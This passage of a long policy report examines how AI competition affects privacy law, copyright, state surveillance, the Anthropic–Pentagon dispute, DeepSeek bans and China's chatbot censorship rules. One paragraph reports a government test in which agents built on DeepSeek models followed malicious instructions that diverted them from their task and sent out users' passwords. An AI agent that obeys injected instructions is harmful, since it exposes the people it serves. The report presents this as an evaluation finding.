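Under the current GDPR, the company may not have to ask Anna's permission. It can claim a legitimate interest, but it has to tell her, explain why it needs posts like hers, and consider whether she could have expected this use when she wrote them. She can object on grounds specific to her situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The post about depression needs a further justification because it concerns her health, though the company might argue that she made it public herself. Jonas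 has the same right to object, but he may never learn that the posts exist.

Something close to this has already happened. In May 2025, Meta began training AI on the public posts of adult users in the EU. It cited legitimate interest as its legal basis and let users object through a form. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to block the training, but the court refused. So the old rule does not protect Anna's public posts very well either.

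Under the Council's text, the company would again claim a legitimate interest. If noyb's reading is correct, the law would presume that this interest outweighs Anna's, and she would have to show why her case was different. The company would also have a clearer exception for the post about depression, provided it followed the safeguards. The Commission's draft had included an unconditional right to object, but noyb says the Council's text keeps the existing right, which applies only in specific cases. Objecting after the training would not help Anna much, since companies cannot easily remove one person's posts from a finished model.

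The difference would be greater for Anna's old private chats. A regulator applying today's test could well decide that she never expected a company to train on them. noyb says the new article would cover those chats too.

None of this is law yet. According to Rudl, Parliament has not agreed its position and is expected to do so in February 2027. It must then negotiate a final text with the Council. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb names Germany as a supporter of the AI clause. Both reports may be true, since the German objections Rudl describes concerned cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment.

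### Copyright and fair use

Many of the texts that developers want most, such as novels and news reports, contain little private information but are under copyright. In the United States, anyone may copy a copyrighted work without permission if the copying is *fair use*. Judges decide this by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. When OpenAI sent the White House its March 2025 submission, in which it also complained about state AI laws, no court had yet ruled on whether training a chatbot on books was fair use.

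OpenAI asked the government to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted works and described this as a matter of national security. If Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies did not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". The argument has some force, because no company could negotiate with everybody who has ever written a web page. If American companies needed permission, a Chinese developer that ignored copyright would have more data to train on.

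More than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers, among them Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney, answered in an open letter that American leadership in AI "must not come at the expense of our essential creative industries", which also earn money abroad and employ millions of people. Publishers replied that developers could buy licences, as OpenAI had already done with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp. Licensing works for large publishers with archives to sell, but it does not solve the problem of web pages.

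OpenAI's premise about China was also too simple. China's rules for public chatbots, in force since 2023, require developers to respect intellectual property in their training data. Chinese officials may not enforce this strictly, but American developers had also been lax about copyright, with both Meta and Anthropic downloading books from pirate libraries.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on those downloads in June 2025. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use because it turned them into something very different, but that keeping millions of pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model could flood the market with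 competing books. In February 2025, another judge, Stephanos Bibas, had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a search tool for lawyers. These rulings do not bind other judges.

Chhabria also called it "ridiculous" to claim that a loss in court would stop AI development, reasoning that companies which expect to earn billions from a product will find a way to pay for what goes into it. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million works. That was a little over a tenth of the $13 billion it raised from investors the same month. Fifteen months later, it had the highest-ranked model in the world. The settlement covered past copying and did not require Anthropic to license books in future, so it does not show what a general duty to pay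 would cost. But Anthropic's progress after the settlement is hard to reconcile with the claim that large copyright payments would let China win the race.

President Trump sided with OpenAI. When he presented his action plan in July 2025, he said developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book that a model learns from, and that China wasn't doing so. Yet his plan did not mention copyright, and in March 2026 the White House said it considered training lawful but would leave the question to the courts. The courts were applying a test from the Copyright Act of 1976 whose listed factors do not include a foreign rival's progress. In the United States, competition has been a leading reason for the companies' demand but has had little visible influence on the rulings.

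The British government tried to change the law itself. British copyright law allows researchers to copy works for computer analysis only if their purpose is non-commercial. In December 2024 the government proposed to let AI companies copy works for this purpose too, unless the owner had opted out. It worried that developers would otherwise train their models in countries with looser rules, a more practical concern than losing a race to China. A lawsuit soon illustrated the problem. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but had to drop its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain.

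Musicians and authors campaigned against the proposal, and the House of Lords repeatedly held up a data bill to win protection for them. Only about 3 per cent of respondents to the government's online survey supported its preferred option. In March 2026 ministers said they no longer had a preferred option and left the law unchanged while they gathered more evidence. Competitiveness was one reason for the proposal, but Britain's creative industries are also internationally competitive, and they persuaded the government to reconsider.

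### Japan's earlier start

Japan made most of these choices sooner. In 2009, when hardly anyone spoke of an AI race, its parliament allowed copying for computer analysis, including by companies. It widened the exception in 2018, and developers may now train on protected works as long as they do not use them for enjoyment, as a reader or viewer would, and do not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Lawmakers wanted to keep copyright law from obstructing new digital services in general, including AI.

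Japanese officials have given competition more weight in the later debate about personal data. In 2025 the country's privacy regulator proposed letting organisations share personal data, including sensitive data, without consent if the recipient used it only to produce statistics or for similar AI development. The reasoning is that a model which learns general patterns from hospital records reveals nothing about any single patient. This holds for a well-made statistical table, but less reliably for a language model, which can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. The government had said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, after Japanese companies fell behind in both. Like officials in Brussels, Japanese officials were trying to catch up, but they also had domestic reasons, such as better medical research.

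Japan's copyright exception was in force well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so Japanese developers already had the legal certainty that OpenAI later asked Washington for. Yet Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American. The exception may have helped Japan in other ways, and OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024. But foreign companies can use the exception as freely as Japanese ones, and other countries can copy it. Singapore passed a similar exception in 2021.

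## Surveillance of a country's own population

Privacy and copyright laws mostly govern what companies do with people's records, but governments use those records too. Competition over AI can increase government surveillance in two ways. First, the state can become a major customer for surveillance AI, which helps the companies that make it and gives officials who want a strong AI industry a reason to keep buying. Second, security agencies can acquire tools for use against foreign rivals and then use them on residents. The best evidence on state purchases comes from China. Americans spent much of 2026 arguing over what their agencies may do with AI.

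### Police purchases and protest in China

The economists who found that Chinese companies produced more software after winning data-rich police contracts also studied why the police were buying facial-recognition technology. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja and colleagues used a database that sorts news articles into events. They collected 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats of boycotts or other dissent. They then matched these reports with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

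When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition software rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

This pattern alone does not prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a larger police budget. The economists therefore used the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether a crowd gathers, but it is not in itself a reason to buy facial recognition. They took 18 weather measurements and let a statistical program choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. The program could also use whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, since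 the weather matters most when people already have something to protest about. They then estimated

purchases next quarter = β × (unrest predicted from the weather) + other factors.

β was between 0.35 and 0.38, larger than in the simple comparison. Weather alone, without information about unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases. If storms had affected police spending directly, this check would probably have revealed it.

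Police had bought facial recognition where there was unrest, so the economists could not measure its effect on unrest simply by comparing prefectures that had a lot of it with those that had little. They instead measured how much unrest rose in weather that made it more likely. This rise was about a quarter smaller in prefectures with one standard deviation more police facial recognition, and at least half smaller where police had also bought cameras. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result does not simply reflect well-run cities that readily adopt new technology.

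This part of the evidence is less certain than the link from unrest to purchases. In the basic version of the test, the estimate was barely distinguishable from chance. The figures also depend on news reports, so they would exaggerate the effect if police with better tools also kept more protests out of the news. The economists reply that Chinese censors seldom target reports of local unrest, and that results were similar for protests, demands and threats taken separately.

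The companies benefited too. The economists called a police contract politically motivated if the prefecture had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after winning its first such contract, a company had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. The gain was also about 10 when the economists compared these companies with ones that had won contracts from other agencies in equally restless places, but it fell to four, and became hard to distinguish from chance, when they adjusted for the size of the company and the contract. The companies with police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. The economists found no sign that companies without contracts were harmed.

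### Whether autocracy stifles innovation

Economists have often expected autocracies to innovate poorly because rulers fear that new technology and economic growth will weaken them, and inventors fear that rulers will seize their profits. The first fear does not apply to facial recognition, which strengthens rulers, so they pay for it. According to Beraja and colleagues, repression and innovation can then reinforce each other, because unrest leads rulers to buy the software, their purchases lead to better software, and the better software helps suppress the next protest.

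This finding is narrower than the claim that autocracy is good for AI. The economists do not think that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Most of the products they counted were small improvements. They studied only facial-recognition companies, so they could not tell whether the police contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI. It is especially doubtful that the finding applies to language models, because they gain little from police video and a chatbot that answers political questions can embarrass the government that paid for it.

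The study also does not show that rivalry with the United States caused the surveillance. Police bought facial recognition after protests in their own prefectures, and would have had the same reason to buy it if no other country had been developing AI. But since 2017 China's national plan has listed social stability alongside industry and defence as a use for AI, and the contracts serve all three aims. An official who wanted to cut back on surveillance would also have to justify removing a source of support for the country's AI companies.

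Democracies can get the benefit without copying this. The economists cite American military research, which helped to produce the internet, as state spending that led to commercial products. A government that wants to support AI companies can buy software for hospitals or tax offices.

### How foreign intelligence reaches residents

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects people in the United States against unreasonable searches, and the government generally needs a warrant from a judge to read their messages. Foreigners abroad have no such protection (Irion, 2026, *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*). Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect these foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.

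Foreign intelligence collection also captures residents' ordinary communication with people abroad. If a woman in Ohio emails a cousin overseas whom the National Security Agency (NSA) is watching, the agency obtains her messages too and stores them in a database that other officials can search. After the racial justice protests of 2020, the FBI searched this foreign intelligence for information on 133 people whom police had arrested in connection with the unrest. Congress had approved the collection to deal with foreign threats, but the FBI could use the existing system to search for information on protesters.

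Stronger competition with China can increase surveillance of US residents even if no official intends it. An agency with better tools for finding Chinese spies will collect and analyse more foreign communications, and will pick up more residents' messages in the process. Some of this work will also take place inside the United States, because foreign spies and hackers operate there.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

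Agencies can also buy records about Americans. A weather app, for example, may send a phone's location to an advertising company, which sells it to a data broker. The broker combines it with other records and sells the result to a government contractor.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that officials do not need a warrant to buy records that are on sale to anyone, because the ruling applies only when they force a company to hand records over. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data on this basis. The NSA later confirmed that it bought some records of Americans' internet use. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for many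 such purchases, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

Defenders of the practice can say that it would be odd to deny American agencies information that an advertiser, or a Chinese company, can buy. But a government can use the information to arrest or deport people, which an advertiser cannot do. The comparison with a Chinese company is stronger, but it supports restricting the sale itself. According to CIGI, the Trump administration did part of this in April 2025 by limiting foreign adversaries' access to Americans' location, health and financial data. Those rules do not protect Americans from their own government.

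AI matters to domestic surveillance because agencies already have more data than people can read. The Defense Intelligence Agency said it had searched its American location data only five times in two and a half years. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to work out from one person's records where they live, whom they meet and which clinics or political meetings they attend. Doing this for a million people would take 1,000 analysts about a year. If a language model could do it for 50 cents a person, the total would be $500,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the cost of labour has protected people who had no legal protection.

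A language model can also interpret material that older software could only count or search for keywords. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) describes contractors who offered the Department of Homeland Security tools to scan millions of social media posts and summarise what they found. The department confirmed that it was using digital tools to search the posts of visa and green card applicants for "extremist" rhetoric and "antisemitic activity". Both terms require judgement, and a model that applies them too broadly will misjudge many people in the same way.

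### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute made public the question of what an agency may do with such tools. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system would select and attack targets without human control. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

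In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also considered Claude too unreliable to control weapons by itself.

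The department's objection was mainly about who decides. Officials did not say that they planned to put Americans under mass surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called the company in real time. If that is accurate, the department had reason to find the arrangement unworkable, since an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a software company to respond.

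Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second implies that the military needs it.

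Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He formally signed the designation on 3 March. Yet the following day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

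### How both sides used the competition with China

Before the dispute became public, Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January described military AI as a race that the faster side would win. It also required "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts. During the dispute, Michael told CBS News that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing.

Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. In his statement refusing the department's terms, he said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But he argued that "in a narrow set of cases" AI could undermine democratic values. In an essay that January, he had called for a hard line against the abuse of AI within democracies. If a democracy seeks the lead in AI to keep it out of the hands of governments that watch everybody,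 using AI to watch its own population defeats part of that purpose.

Competition with China is more relevant to the weapons restriction than to the surveillance restriction. If Chinese forces used autonomous weapons that reacted faster than people could, an American military without them might be at a disadvantage, although that would not make Claude reliable enough to control such weapons. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not weaken American forces in a battle in the Pacific. It could hinder the search for Chinese agents inside the United States, but Anthropic's terms already allowed foreign intelligence work. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael cited the company's supposed ability to tamper with its models and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", rather than the risk of losing to China.

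### OpenAI's contract and its revision

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Critics soon found a gap in the surveillance clause. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the original contract mentioned only "private information", which left the department free to use data it had bought from brokers.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Department of War agreed to adjust the text of their agreement after a backlash. Under the new clause, the department may not "intentionally" use the system to spy on "U.S. persons and nationals" at home, and the ban covers "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the company's services.

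The revision was an improvement because it covered the kind of data that the law protects least, but some of its wording is still flexible. The word "intentionally" may leave out information about Americans that an agency gathers while looking for someone else. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* also quotes the clause as beginning with "Consistent with applicable laws". A lawyer could read that as a promise to go no further than the law requires, which would bring back the problem that Amodei had raised. In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" usually means citizens and permanent residents, so a student living in Ohio on a visa might not be covered.

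OpenAI says it does not rely on the contract alone. It runs the models on its own cloud service, with its own safety systems and cleared staff involved. Anthropic had no comparable control, since it could neither see what the department asked Claude nor shut Claude down. But Irion doubts that a company with heavy debts and a large military customer will restrain that customer for long. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, supported the new wording but said, in remarks TechRadar quotes, that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

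The department's acceptance of the clause weakens its case against Anthropic. It had said that no supplier could restrict lawful uses, but days later it accepted written limits on using purchased data, which is generally lawful to buy. The two sets of terms may have differed in ways that mattered to the department, especially in who would interpret them. Even so, officials evidently thought they could give up at least some domestic surveillance and still compete.

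### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Anthropic had also presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

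But the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court ruled against Anthropic 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

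The two majority judges had signalled their reasoning in May, when they suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could together justify the supply-risk label (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Unpredictability is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

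Lin's ruling did not stop the department from removing Claude. Outlook Business reported that it planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. But elsewhere in the government, the NSA had begun using Mythos by April, according to news reports that Lin cited. Mythos is a newer Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws.

Neither case settled whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Lin had written in an earlier ruling that such questions were "not for this Court to answer". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticised the designation, agreed that they belong to Congress.

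### Linking federal databases

The government also holds a great deal of data it does not need to buy, including tax returns, benefit claims and immigration files. On 20 March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to "eliminate information silos" and share unclassified data with one another. Newspapers reported that the White House had chosen Palantir, a data analysis company with many military and police customers, to build a combined database. CIGI notes that Palantir called those reports incorrect.

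In CIGI's commentary, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno see the order as an imitation of China. In 2014 the Chinese government announced that agencies would pool data on citizens and companies to judge their creditworthiness and encourage approved behaviour. The results were mixed, and the scheme led to corruption and distrust. But the official reason for the American order was to fight fraud and waste, which a government could want to do without any interest in AI. The link with competition is more indirect. Eric Schmidt told Congress in 2020 that separate agency databases were holding back American AI, so an order that joins them also serves people who want more training data.

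The Privacy Act of 1974 was meant to prevent agencies from assembling a single file on everyone. It requires each agency to justify the records it collects, limit how it uses them, and let people see and correct their own. An exception lets agencies disclose records for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose they were collected for, and officials can interpret this broadly. Aaronson and Moreno want Congress to narrow the exception and ban a unified database.

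In April 2025 the tax authority agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were trying to deport. Many immigrants without legal status had filed returns because the government had long told them it would keep their information confidential. Judges have disagreed about whether the sharing was lawful, but either way, some of these immigrants now have a reason to stop filing. Aaronson and Moreno warn that people who distrust the government will give it false information or none, which would make its data worse for AI and every other use.

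### Whether "within the law" is enough

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, defended the Defense Department's position in its response to Lin's ruling. Joel Thayer, a lawyer there, argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot build itself into military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike chief executives, elected leaders answer to voters. Security services also face opponents who will use the best AI they can get, so an American agency with a worse tool may miss an attack that it would have detected with a better one. If a use of AI is wrong, Congress can ban it for every supplier.

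This is a good argument against relying on companies, and Anthropic's experience supports it. The department found a replacement within hours, so the company's refusal could not protect anyone for long. A company can also change its terms when it has new owners or needs money.

This argument is less convincing as a defence of "all lawful uses", because it assumes that legislators have considered the use and decided to allow it. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. The Supreme Court went further in *Carpenter* by recognising that a long location record reveals far more than any single point on a map, but it did not rule on government purchases of such records. When Congress wrote those two laws, an agency that wanted to know everything about a person had to assign someone to the task, which gave it a reason to choose its targets carefully.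 Congress never had to decide whether an agency could monitor everybody this closely, so the absence of a ban is poor evidence that it would approve.

A warrant requirement for purchased data would fill much of this gap, but it would also make some useful searches difficult. To get a warrant, an officer usually has to name a suspect and give reasons. Analysing a whole population's records is most useful when there is no suspect yet, such as when looking for an unknown foreign agent whose movements resemble those of agents already caught. A legislator who thinks such searches are worthwhile could allow them only for foreign espionage, require a judge to approve the method, and ban any other use of the results. The FBI's searches for information on arrested protesters suggest that the ban would be the hardest part to enforce.

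## Which AI systems and answers citizens can reach

Governments can also affect what people learn from AI, by keeping out a rival country's systems or by influencing the answers that domestic systems give. China does both. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), it began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and that August it introduced rules requiring developers to restrict political content. The United States has since taken milder steps of both kinds. American officials justify restrictions on Chinese products mainly by the personal data those products collect. Rivalry with China is therefore a reason to protect data, as it was for some lawmakers in the debate over a federal privacy law.

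### Bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app became popular around the world in January 2025. The company stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Italy's data protection authority asked what data the company was collecting and why. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

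South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February. It later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and revised its policy, and downloads resumed in late April. The South Korean and Italian regulators both relied on privacy laws that apply to every company. Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT on similar grounds in 2023, so its action against DeepSeek did not single out a Chinese product.

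Other governments banned DeepSeek only from their own devices. Australia, Taiwan and several US states did so within weeks. The US government waited much longer to issue a general ban. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security made public an order to remove DeepSeek from the systems of civilian federal agencies. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order to late July. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the department said DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", such as servers in China and the chance that the Chinese government could obtain sensitive data.

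Any employer can decide which software its staff use, and Americans can still use DeepSeek on their own computers (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). But agencies must also remove third-party services that use DeepSeek's models, according to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. An American company can run those models on American servers, which largely removes the worry about data reaching China.

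The government has a better reason to ban these services: the models themselves may be insecure. In September 2025 CAISI tested AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the task. In the simulation, some of them sent out users' passwords. This kind of weakness matters wherever the server is, though DeepSeek has released newer models since the test.

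DeepSeek called the US ban on its AI in government systems an "overstretching of the concept of national security", and the Chinese government also criticised it, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). China's own restriction is far broader because it blocks ChatGPT for the whole population.

Some American politicians want to go further. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, it could have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. Congress has not passed it. Cooper (2026) reported in *CNBC* in July that the government also wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese models, which many firms were adopting to cut costs. Restricting companies would affect much more of the economy than a ban on government devices,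 and the companies' customers might never learn which model they could no longer use.

### The TikTok law and the Supreme Court

Congress had already passed a law against TikTok, a Chinese app with about 170 million American users. The April 2024 law gave its owner, ByteDance, about nine months to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute or support the app in the United States. The company and some users sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

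Congress had two main reasons for the law. China might obtain Americans' data from ByteDance, and it might secretly influence which videos Americans saw. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on the basis of the first reason. Its reasoning went as follows:

1. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech enough for the First Amendment to apply.
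2. They treated the law as neutral about content, because it depended on who controlled TikTok and not on what people said there. They therefore applied a moderately demanding test, under which the government needs an important aim and must not restrict far more speech than that aim requires.
3. They accepted data protection as an important aim. TikTok collected users' locations, messages and contacts, and Chinese law could require ByteDance to hand data over. The government did not have to prove that China had already used the data for spying, as long as its fear was a reasonable inference.
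4. They found the law narrow enough because TikTok could continue under a new owner.
5. They concluded that Congress would have passed the law to protect data even without the worry about content.

The Court did not decide whether fear of foreign propaganda would have been enough. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning, was glad it left that question open. He wrote that one person's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". American newspapers also choose what to show readers without explaining every choice.

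President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the app kept collecting data for another year. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a joint venture with mostly American and other non-Chinese investors, keeping just under 20 per cent. The delay is hard to reconcile with the urgency the government had described to the Court, though it does not prove that the threat was invented.

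### Limits on selling data to China

The United States has also restricted transfers of data that Americans give to other companies. The Justice Department wrote the rules under President Biden, and they took effect in April 2025 under President Trump. They cover transfers to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies that those countries control. The rules apply to location records from more than 1,000 devices, health or financial records of more than 10,000 people, and genetic data on more than 100 people. Removing names does not exempt a dataset, because a buyer may still be able to work out whom the records describe.

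The rules ban some transactions, such as sales by data brokers, and allow others under security conditions. Biden cited AI as one reason for the order behind them, warning that foreign governments could use large datasets to build AI systems and to find people to blackmail.

However, the protection depends on the buyer. Suppose a data broker has location records from 5,000 phones in Ohio. Federal law bars it from selling them to a company in Shanghai but lets it sell them to a French company if the contract forbids resale to China. The broker can generally also sell them to an advertiser in Chicago or to the FBI.

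Congress has also been more willing to restrict data sales to foreign adversaries than to the American government. In March 2024 the House voted 414 to 0 to stop data brokers from selling sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries, and the measure became law the next month along with the TikTok law. The House only narrowly approved the bill requiring a court order for many of the American government's own purchases, and that bill died in the Senate. Representatives also could not agree on a general privacy law.

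A general privacy law might protect Americans better, even from China, because if companies collected less data, there would be less to steal or resell. A Chinese agency can buy data through a front company or steal it, as Chinese hackers stole the personnel files of millions of American government workers in a breach discovered in 2015. CSET describes how someone could combine those files with location records and face recognition to identify American service members.

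Supporters of the targeted rules can reply that a general privacy law usually lets a company keep whatever data it needs for its service, and that Chinese officials could still demand this data from ByteDance. That is a good reason to have both kinds of law, but it doesn't justify letting the broker in Ohio sell to everyone else.

### The right to receive foreign information

A ban on a foreign product also affects the Americans who want to use it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a law that made the Post Office hold certain mail from abroad if officials judged it to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the recipient a card and delivered the mail only if the recipient requested it by returning the card. Corliss Lamont, a publisher of political pamphlets, sued when the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him.

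All eight justices who took part ruled for Lamont. Anyone who wanted the magazine had to tell the government so, and the Court thought this would frighten many people off, especially teachers and others who could lose their jobs. Justice William Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that free speech would mean little if people had no right to receive ideas. Without that right, he wrote, there would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". The reader's right did not depend on whether the Chinese publisher had rights under the American constitution.

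The TikTok ruling left this right in place but showed that the government can override it for a strong enough reason unrelated to ideas. Suppose Congress banned Americans from downloading Chinese model weights, and a student in Michigan wanted to run a small Chinese model on her laptop. Nothing she types would have to leave the laptop, so the concern about data collection that decided the TikTok case would be a very weak justification for the ban, and the government would need a different one.

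If the government justified the law by saying that the model repeats Chinese propaganda, its case would closely resemble the one it lost in 1965. If it instead said that the model contains security flaws or could help people build weapons, courts would be more likely to uphold the law because that reason does not concern political ideas, provided the government could show that the danger was real and that a narrower rule would not work.

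The student would also have to persuade a court that weights count as speech, a question the Supreme Court has not decided. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for weights is weaker, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and no Chinese author has chosen the sentences the model will produce. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But people use these models to learn about history and politics, and the right in *Lamont* belongs to the person receiving the information.

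A download ban would also make Chinese censorship harder to study, because many of the researchers who have measured it downloaded the models and ran them on their own machines.

### China's rules on chatbots

China's censors usually make companies censor their own services, and the 2023 rules on generative AI follow that approach. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that, among other things, incites separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch.

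*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes how developers comply. They submit a test of 2,000 questions on political and other risks. For at least 90 per cent of them, the model must either refuse or answer within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless questions. Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration.

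These rules give a developer good reason to censor too much. It could lose its approval if its model answers a question it should have refused, but a user who is wrongly refused an answer can only complain. The harmless questions used in testing are not public, and CEIAS thinks the companies probably write them. A developer could choose questions about cooking and geography, pass easily, and still have a model that refuses harmless questions about protest.

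Officials also check services after launch. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which companies had to improve their filters for politically sensitive and pornographic material. The regulator can fine companies or shut down services that break the rules.

These rules extend controls that China had applied to websites and social media for decades, so rivalry with the United States probably did not cause them. Competition may even have softened them, since a government that wants to lead in AI has a reason not to make its developers' work impossible. A draft from April 2023 made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data. Under the final version, providers must take effective steps to improve that accuracy, and systems that companies develop without offering them to the Chinese public are exempt.

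### The American order on "woke AI"

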